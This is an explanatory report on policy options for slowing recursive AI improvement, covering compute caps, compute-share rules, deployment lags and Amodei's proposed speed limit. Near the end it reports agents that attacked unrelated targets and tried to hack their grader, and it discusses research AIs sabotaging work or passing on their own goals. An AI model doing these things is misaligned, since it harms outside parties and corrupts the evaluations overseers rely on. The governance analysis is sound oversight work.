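# Compute caps or limits on AI research ability as a brake on recursive AI improvement

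## How AI research turns into more capable AI, and where a limit could act

Recursive improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades, people did all the work of AI research and the process stayed hypothetical. At leading AI companies, AI systems now write much of the code, run experiments and propose some of them.

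A government that wants to slow recursive AI improvement could limit access to chips, on the view that turning an idea into a better model requires a great deal of computing power. Or it could keep the most capable AI systems from being used to build their successors. Which it should choose depends on where labour and computing power enter the research process, and how much of each is needed.

### Around the loop

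Research starts with an idea, such as a new way to order the training data. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, class generating ideas as a research scientist's work, along with designing experiments, interpreting odd results and deciding which projects get chips. People can do this work with almost no computing power, but an AI system needs chips to generate every word of its reasoning.

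Next, someone has to run the experiment, which means writing the code, starting the job, watching for crashes and fixing bugs. Toner and colleagues call these research engineer tasks. The test uses computing power, often to train small models with and without the change and then to try larger ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that researchers and chips limit each other's usefulness, because researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without chips, and chips sit idle if nobody has a test worth running.

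In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the results of a project in which agents built on its Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic concludes that this kind of work now takes almost no human time, though it still requires compute.

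Changes that succeed in the experiments go into a training run for a new model. This step needs many chips and relatively little labour. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the typical time for a new top model at about three months and treats that wait as the main delay in the loop. Fine-tuning and other adjustments to an already trained model take much less time, so a developer can complete a shorter loop without a new large run.

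Developers then use the better model to work on further ideas and code. Toner and colleagues found that companies often start using a new model for their own research before they release it. One workshop participant from a leading company described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Developers also use models at massive scale to filter training data and grade the output of other models, and all of this work runs on chips.

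Besides the software loop described so far, Forethought describes two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips or AI and robots build more of them. Each cycle of these loops takes many months to years, because factories have to adopt the new designs or companies have to build new factories. The software loop has the shortest delay and needs no new hardware, so it is the natural first target for a brake.

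### What the chips are doing

A developer uses its chips for three main kinds of work. Training compute is the computing power used to train a given model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas before and between the main training runs. Inference compute is used to run an existing model, either for paying customers or for the developer's own staff and AI agents. Research compute is all the compute used to make AI more capable, which includes experiments, training and the inference that runs AI researchers, but not the inference that serves customers.

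The line between training and inference is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on how well they scored. Making the attempts is inference, but its purpose is training. Customer conversations are also hard to classify if the company later trains on them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) count the attempts as internal inference and put customer traffic that is later used for training in a separate category.

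The final training run, which produces a released model, seems to take only about a tenth of research compute, even though training runs get most of the attention in policy. This figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors implied that it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

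The estimate is rough. The investor documents dated from September 2024 and included a projection for the last quarter. Part of the $5 billion rests on an accounting guess, because the reports gave $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years" and Epoch assumed two. The cost of GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Its training run cost about $130 million using Epoch's low figures for chips, days and hourly price, and about $1.2 billion using the high ones. That is between 3% and 24% of the total, though either extreme would need every guess to err in the same direction.

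Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at two Chinese developers that had published accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million in research compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on research compute. The percentages for all three companies are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the arithmetic performed is probably higher than its share of spending.

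Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. These figures support the view that research dominates, but they don't show how much of the research spending went to final runs. A tenth is a fair estimate of that share for OpenAI in 2024, but applying it to the largest developers at the end of 2026 is an extrapolation.

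### Effective compute

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on chips, or FLOP. But FLOP alone don't determine how capable the resulting model is, because developers keep finding methods that need fewer of them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogues 36 such innovations in the methods behind just two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute. Effective compute combines the two quantities:

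effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and a year later finds a training method that is twice as efficient. A second run of 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also doubles the size of the run, effective compute reaches 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

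A rule written in FLOP limits the first factor, compute, but still allows the second, software efficiency, to grow. Researchers have measured the rate of that growth in several ways and still dispute it. The same formula helps define a "software intelligence explosion" precisely, as accelerating progress driven by AI-made software improvements while the stock of chips stays fixed, so that all the growth comes from the second factor.

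### Where each limit acts

Five kinds of rule would have different effects on a developer that plans to finish training a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model in January.

A compute threshold acts at the training run. If the law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a run that reaches it triggers legal duties, which might include notifying a regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks, but the threshold doesn't by itself forbid anything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it only as a filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because training compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine what should happen next.

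A training cap acts at the same step, but it bans runs above a set size. With the cap at 10^26 FLOP, the developer cannot do the planned run. It can still train a model with half the compute, run as many experiments as it likes, and use its best existing model to look for more efficient methods.

A research compute cap covers the compute used for experiments, the training run and AI systems that do research. If Epoch is about right that final training runs account for a tenth of this spending, the cap covers some ten times as much spending as a rule on final runs. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers the research cap because most algorithmic progress comes from the other nine tenths, and would keep a training cap only as a backstop. The blogger acknowledges in a note that the estimate of a tenth rests on one lab in one year,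 plus the smaller Chinese disclosures.

Such a cap can be a fixed amount of compute per company per year, as felipecalerof proposes, or a share of each company's compute, as Larsen and Dean propose, with 15% as their example. The difference matters when companies are buying chips quickly, because under a 15% cap a developer that doubles its stock of chips may also double its research compute. Either version needs a definition of which research counts as making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to leave room for safety work and serving customers.

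A deployment lag delays the use of a finished model in AI research without restricting the training run that produces it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A developer that finished training a model in January could sell it that month but could not use it for research until October. In January, its researchers would use models from the previous April or earlier.

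A capability freeze acts at the same point but replaces the age limit with a fixed capability limit, such as a maximum score on an index that combines many benchmarks. If the January model scores above the limit, the developer may sell it but may not use it for AI research while the rule is in force. The AI permitted for research therefore stops improving once it reaches the limit, whereas under a deployment lag it keeps improving, nine months behind the best model. The AI Futures Project thinks one country acting alone could sustain a freeze only if the limit were fairly high. The strictest rule of this type would ban all use of AI in AI research.

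A training cap makes developers train smaller models, which are less capable at medicine and bookkeeping as well as at AI research. Deployment lags and capability freezes are research-ability limits, which restrict what developers may use a model for. Developers can still make the model as capable as they can and release it to customers, who would get it before the company's own researchers, the reverse of the present order. These limits require someone to look at what a model is doing inside a company and decide whether it counts as AI research.

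The two approaches also overlap, because AI researchers run on chips. A cap on research compute limits how many AI researchers can work at once and how many experiments they can run, while a deployment lag limits how capable each one is.

### Why the choice became practical in 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and a government could restrict that work. Until recently, such a restriction would have had little effect. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. How much this speeds up research is harder to determine.

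On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, so that the option exists if the world needs it. They did not call for a pause. They turned to government because, they argued, competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told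 reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The signatories did not specify the tools. A week later, the AI Futures Project published its list of options, which included the nine-month deployment lag and minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. The minimum shares would reduce the compute left for making AI more capable. The project advised the government to pick either the lag or the minimum shares.

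## The case for capping computing power

The minimum shares are one of several proposals that rest on the same argument about chips:

1. A research idea makes AI more capable only after someone has tested it in experiments and trained a model with it.
2. Experiments and training both need a lot of compute.
3. Compute comes from chips, which are physical, costly and countable, and only a few firms can make them.
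4. So a limit on compute slows progress however good the researchers are, and a government can enforce it.

### From ideas to chips

Researchers, human or AI, are often wrong about which ideas will work, and some ideas work only at a large scale. The blogger felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. This method would have achieved little on a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), even if researchers had spent a lot of compute looking for it.

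One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 of these chips for about a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run would cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices for a faster chip. Each experiment is much smaller, but if OpenAI's 2024 spending is typical, experiments and other development work together cost more than the final training runs.

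Chips are also easier to control than software, which people can copy for almost nothing and send across borders. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Aguirre concludes that a government could enforce a limit with the cooperation of a few large companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats this supply chain as a significant source of leverage, though its author is fairly pessimistic about regulation overall.

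The claim that a limit works "however good the researchers are" is the most ambitious part of the argument. It can be true even if better researchers get somewhat more out of each chip, as long as they can't make up for most of the compute they lose. Heim and Koessler defend the narrower claim that, with a given training method, a developer can't cut the compute for a model without making it less capable. But AI researchers also work on improving the training method. The argument for a cap therefore also depends on the claim that finding better methods takes a lot of compute.

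### Thresholds that trigger duties

Lawmakers first used compute to decide which AI models deserve scrutiny. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that no other measure suited this purpose as well. Compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Developers with larger budgets also tend to use more of it, so a threshold spares small companies.

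Compute is, however, a crude measure of danger. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to pose more risk, but none of these relationships is precise. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter and to base most safety measures on tests of the models themselves.

The EU AI Act follows roughly this plan. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A training run of that size cost about $7 million at 2024 prices. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5's training was $130 million, so the largest models are well above the threshold.

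The chapter with these duties has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to address problems such as missing technical standards. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

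The Act may also cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) explains in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. That matters for recursive improvement, because developers often use new models for research before releasing them. But the Act doesn't cap training compute, so a developer that fulfils its duties may train a model with 10^27 operations or any other number.

American rules have worked the same way. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The government has since rescinded the order. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, uses the same figure to define a frontier model but does not cap compute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which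 companies design and disclose their own risk practices and public bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) includes a recommendation for a power to cap "the development and use of recursive self-improvement". It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The press release mentions no amount of compute, and the power is so far only a recommendation.

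### Aguirre's hard caps

Some advocates want to turn the threshold into a prohibition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, has as its main provision a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes two specific caps:

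- **Total compute:** no more than 10^27 FLOP may go into any output of a model, including the training behind it.
- **Speed:** no system may run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second.

Aguirre estimates that the speed cap equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running one system. A cluster working at that speed would reach the cap on total compute in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. The speed cap applies to connected AI systems as a whole, so a large team of AIs researching one result together would have to share it.

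Developers would have to report the compute behind any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the caps, the US government first asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within a year, it requires them to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers showed that larger models were safe.

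When Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025, 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. The cap was meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre accepts that a cap this high probably wouldn't prevent AI capable enough to disrupt society, and also proposes strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems.

### From training runs to research compute

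Aguirre's rules for counting training compute include the compute used to prepare data and fine-tune a model. If a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, they also include the compute used to train the larger model. But they exclude trial models that people examine and discard, so under a training cap the search for better methods can continue at full speed.

One alternative to a research compute cap is to ban certain research directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines limits on training runs with a legal prohibition on research that advances toward superintelligence. Such a prohibition requires officials to judge what each project is for and how dangerous its results might be. Under a cap, a company can choose its own projects within an overall compute budget, although someone still has to separate the compute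 used for research from the compute that serves customers.

Felipecalerof also values a research cap because it lets a government control the speed of that search, tightening or loosening the limit as evidence comes in. A temporary pause on large training runs doesn't allow this, and progress can catch up after it ends.

A company's research involves many separate computing jobs, which are harder to monitor than one enormous training run. Felipecalerof admits this but points out that AI companies already have to track their compute carefully for their own purposes.

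### A cap, a tax and a backstop

Felipecalerof proposes combining three restrictions. A hard cap would limit each company's total research compute per year, measured in FLOP across all its activities, including failed runs. Below the cap, companies would pay a progressive tax on compute, with a marginal rate that rises as they use more. A separate training cap would limit the size of any single run.

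Suppose, using invented numbers, that the research cap is 100 units a year, the tax starts at 40 units and the training cap is 20 units. A startup that uses 5 units pays no tax. A company that uses 70 pays tax on 30 of them, at a rising rate. No company may use more than 100 units a year, or more than 20 to train a single model. Felipecalerof leaves the real numbers open.

The cap and the tax address different kinds of harm. If crossing some level of AI progress could suddenly lead to a catastrophe, a government wants to be sure that no company crosses it, and a cap provides that certainty by limiting the quantity of compute. Other harms, such as institutions failing to keep up, grow gradually. For those, felipecalerof prefers a tax because companies can keep their most valuable research and give up the rest. The tax also raises money to prepare for AI's effects. But companies will pay more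 for compute as AI becomes more useful, so a fixed tax rate will slow them less and less.

The training cap is there because a research cap works slowly. Running fewer experiments this year means methods improve less in later years, but it does little to stop a company from using its existing methods in a much larger training run. The training cap also guards against false accounting. A company might record some experiments as computing used to serve customers, but it would have more trouble disguising a huge training run.

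A company could earn a higher research cap by getting regulators to approve a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the company can manage faster progress. Safety research would then bring a commercial reward. Felipecalerof rejects tradable permits like those for carbon emissions because a computing operation poses a different risk at a leading AI laboratory than at a startup, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a company emits it.

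The scheme has some gaps, as felipecalerof acknowledges. A company could split itself into several legal entities, each with its own cap, unless regulators counted their computing power together. Companies also learn from published research and from each other, so progress across the field might continue even while each company slowed down. At first, the cap would hold back only the leading companies. Their competitors could catch up, which could increase some risks by giving more companies dangerous capabilities.

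Felipecalerof isn't sure a slowdown is desirable now or ever will be, but proposes preparing the scheme in case one becomes necessary.

### Moving compute to other uses

A government can also cap the *share* of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean published a plan in which companies would regularly disclose how they divide up their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then move much of it to other work. Their example allocation looks like this:

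| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute used to make AI more capable, including customer traffic used for training, falls from 66% to 20%. About seven tenths of the freed compute goes to customers, and the rest goes to misuse classifiers and other research. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular company. Larsen and Dean estimate that their slightly stricter 15% cap would gain about a year.

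Larsen and Dean's definition covers any work that makes AI more capable, including generating and filtering data, even if the same work also improves safety. It has many difficult edge cases, but they think the exact boundary matters less than preventing companies from making large gains in capability with compute that falls outside it.

Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and Dean's plan, had proposed that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for training, experiments and AI researchers working on capabilities. A company that had been spending 64% of its compute on capabilities research would have to cut that share to 5%, leaving this research with about 8% of its former compute, compared with about 30% in the November example.

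The August plan also differs in how it handles work that improves both safety and capabilities. According to the plan, regulators would struggle to separate the two, because companies know more about their own research than regulators do and much of it serves both purposes. The plan would therefore require companies to publish the results and code from the share of compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to find a better training method would pay for the discovery and then have to share it with its competitors.

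Publication would remove much of the temptation to cheat, but it could make the safety research less useful, because a company might avoid testing its best models if it had to reveal how they work. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little damage even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rules work well. Even then, the project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly, for an effective total of about 10%.

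The project considers limits based on expert estimates of risk better in principle, because they would restrict only dangerous progress. But it worries that a government could use such estimates to punish a company it disliked. With compute shares, every leading company faces the same percentage, so favouritism is easier to see.

### Fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers

Because AI researchers need chips too, both Larsen and Dean and the AI Futures Project count them against the limit, so they compete with experiments for the same budget:

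compute for AI researchers + compute for experiments + compute for training ≤ research compute cap

Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 640,000 for capabilities research, with 100,000 running AI researchers and 540,000 running experiments and training. It then has to cut the research total to 190,000, as in Larsen and Dean's example. If it keeps all its AI researchers, it has 90,000 chips left for experiments and training, a sixth of what it had before. If it cuts both uses in proportion, the AI researchers get about 30,000 chips and experiments and training get about 160,000. It can choose another split, but every extra AI researcher leaves less compute for testing ideas.

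A cap on research compute would limit how many copies of an AI researcher a developer could run. This is an important advantage because copying AI researchers is one of the main ways recursive improvement could speed up. A training cap alone would let a developer run copies of its best permitted model on its spare chips. But even a research compute cap doesn't stop a developer from replacing its AI researchers with better ones, which is why other proposals limit research ability directly.

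A developer might also try to get around the limit by having an outside firm do the research as a customer, so that the compute would count as customer service. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outsiders and from training on customer data. Felipecalerof would apply the limit to any computing or paid AI access that a company controls and that benefits its research.

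### What happens to harmless uses

One objection is that most AI has nothing to do with recursive improvement, and a blunt limit would hinder people who use chips to translate documents, look for new drugs or run small businesses. Supporters of research compute caps largely agree. Felipecalerof opposes a ban on new data centers because it would restrict the use of existing AI as much as the development of better AI. The ban would also affect specialized systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

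To limit the harm to users and companies, supporters of a cap mainly propose exempting the compute used to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, that compute more than doubles, so existing services could become cheaper or more widely available. Companies would also keep earning money from their chips, which should make the limit easier for them to accept. A training cap would have little effect on small and specialized systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4.

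Small developers need a separate exemption. A new company with no customers may spend nearly all its compute on research, so a rule that 70% must go to customers would keep it from starting. The AI Futures Project applies its minimum shares only to frontier AI companies, and felipecalerof's tax begins above a floor that small companies would not reach. Regulators would have to revise such floors over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a floor set at a fixed number of operations would apply to smaller and smaller companies.

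These exemptions protect what people can do with today's models, but a cap would still delay the benefits of better ones. A general-purpose model that is better at AI research will often be better at medicine too. Aguirre calls the delay to cures for diseases "a real cost", but thinks specialized AI tools would provide most of the benefits and people can wait for the rest until developers know how to build more capable systems safely.

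## The case for limiting the research ability of AI

A cap on research compute limits how many AI systems a company can run as researchers at once, but each system can still get better at research. Some proposals therefore restrict which models may do AI research instead of limiting compute. Their supporters expect better AI researchers to keep finding ways to get more out of whatever chips the law allows, so they want to keep the newest models out of AI research. A better model would then no longer speed up the development of its successor.

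### The feedback

An AI that does AI research can speed up a company's research repeatedly, because it helps to produce its own successor, whereas hiring ten more engineers speeds it up once. If one model makes research 10% faster, its successor arrives sooner and might make research 20% faster, which brings the following model sooner still.

There is good evidence that AI already speeds up research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But the argument also requires the speed-up to grow from one model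 to the next, which a single measurement can't establish.

Some discoveries by AI researchers raise capability without more chips by improving algorithmic efficiency, the second factor in effective compute. Amodei mentions that AI companies have for years used models to make the calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data.

A training cap limits how much compute a training run uses, but not how efficiently the run uses it. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and AI systems doing research double algorithmic efficiency every year. After three years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods. The government could lower the cap each year, but if the AI systems are also getting better at research, efficiency doubles faster and the cap has to fall faster. A cap on research compute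 is harder to get around because the search for better methods also uses the capped compute. How much harder depends on how well good researchers can make up for missing experiments, which is the main dispute between the two camps.

If a company may not use its new models for research, building a better model doesn't give it a better AI researcher, however many chips it has. With twice as many chips, it could run twice as many copies of an old model and would probably make faster progress, but nothing those copies discovered would make them better at research. A permanent limit on research ability therefore stops better models from speeding up the research that produces their successors, while a deployment lag only delays this feedback.

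### Lags, freezes and bans

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives two ways to define a deployment lag. Either the models a company uses for research must be at least a certain number of months old, or they must be no more capable than the models the company had that many months ago. The second definition would let a company build a new research model that is cheaper to run or easier to monitor.

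A capability freeze can also be defined by a date. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests either a six-month lag or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. With a date, the regulator doesn't have to measure capability, but companies often keep training a model after it is finished, so the rule would have to specify whether a January model with six more months of training still counts as a January model.

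Freezes can create an overhang. While the freeze lasts, the company may keep training better models for its customers. When it ends, the company's researchers could switch from the old model to one several generations better. Under a lag, the permitted models keep improving, so the jump at the end is no larger than the progress made during the lag.

A full ban on AI in AI research would settle any dispute about which models are allowed. It would also take away tools that researchers have relied on for years, including those used for the efficiency and data-filtering work that Amodei calls mundane. Engineers at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, would have to write it themselves again. The AI Futures Project considers a lag easier for one country to sustain than a full ban.

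Whichever rule a government chose, it would have to define when a new model comes into existence. Developers save many checkpoints during training, which are copies of the model at successive stages, and their staff could start using any of them. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the wait works like this:

1. The developer sends an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint that identifies that exact version of the model.
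2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing, though they may continue to train it.
3. When the wait is over, they may use it throughout the company.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear only during long tasks or when many agents work together.

The rule applies when a checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The regulator adds up small upgrades, so a developer can't avoid the rule by making a series of them. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example if a model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could stop it.

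annawang decided against also stopping the training of the next checkpoint during the wait. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in algorithms would pile up in the meantime.

Inspectors would still need to know what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

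### Internal use and public release

A lag or freeze can apply only to a company's own use of a model, or it can also delay the model's public release. elifland and romeo call the second kind "uniform".

An AI company's staff can use a model long before the public can. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using its model Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. The essay warns against safety rules that delay only the public release. An AI system that does AI research can influence the goals of the models it helps to build. If it has bad goals, its successors may have them too, and it may be too late to intervene by the time the company is ready to release a successor. Meanwhile, people outside the company would have little idea of what AI could do.

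The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if companies also slow development and internal use. If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay says companies should release it to the public before using it for research. Delaying only internal use would automatically produce this order.

Public release also speeds up AI research elsewhere, which is plausibly its biggest drawback, according to the essay. If the wait applied only to a company's own models, two competitors could rent each other's newest ones. The AI Futures Project's version prevents this by covering any AI that a company uses for AI research, whoever made it. But a company in a country without the rule could still use the new model, or train its own on the new model's outputs. Developers could try to block customers from using a public model for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to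 do.

A uniform rule would also keep the new model from competitors, but patients, programmers and everyone else would have to wait for it. The wait might be worthwhile for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. The essay accepts that delaying the release of the first such models would probably reduce the danger in the short term, but says the effect in later years is less certain because a public release also lets more people work on defences against misuse.

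### The nine-month lag

One reason the AI Futures Project gives for its nine-month lag is that the lag slows progress most if recursive improvement turns out to be fast, which is when a slowdown is most valuable. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much might also accept the lag, since on their view it would slow progress little.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. With a lag of *L* months, that model is *L* months old:

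rate of improvement now = *k* × capability *L* months ago

Here *k* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate *r*, which satisfies *r* = *k*e^(−*rL*). The table shows capability's doubling time in months with no wait and with three different wait lengths.

| No wait | 14 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 29.6 |
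| 6 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

A nine-month lag makes each doubling take more than four times as long if capability would otherwise double every month, but less than a quarter longer if it would otherwise double every two years. Under a freeze, capability rises by the same amount each month instead of growing exponentially. The real loop also depends on experiments and human researchers, which would change the numbers. But a fixed wait will slow any process in which new models quickly produce newer ones more than it slows a process that takes years.

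The AI Futures Project also argues that a lag postpones the time when an AI system doing research could sabotage the work or pass its own goals on to the next model. Amodei's September essay describes a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. An AI system that behaved this way while doing research could corrupt the results its developer uses to judge the next model. With a nine-month lag, the models doing research would be less capable of hiding such behaviour, and people would have had nine months to look for it.

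Competition with China limits how long a lag the United States can accept if it acts alone. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that American companies' AI was about four to eight months ahead of Chinese companies' in capability. If only the United States imposed a nine-month lag, Chinese researchers could therefore be working with slightly better AI than American researchers. China wouldn't necessarily take the lead, because much of its progress comes from copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models. The project estimates that even if American development stopped completely, China would take about a year to catch up.

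### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed writing a shorter wait into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees.
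- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that AI models build their successors, which then build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. Under the proposed speed limit, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

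The 90-day wait before each new model can work on the next doesn't by itself require people to take part in the research. A company could automate all of it and still comply. But people would at least have that time to examine each model before it began work on its successor.

For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, staff may still use the model for safety and security work, and Amodei presents the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

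Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reported that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

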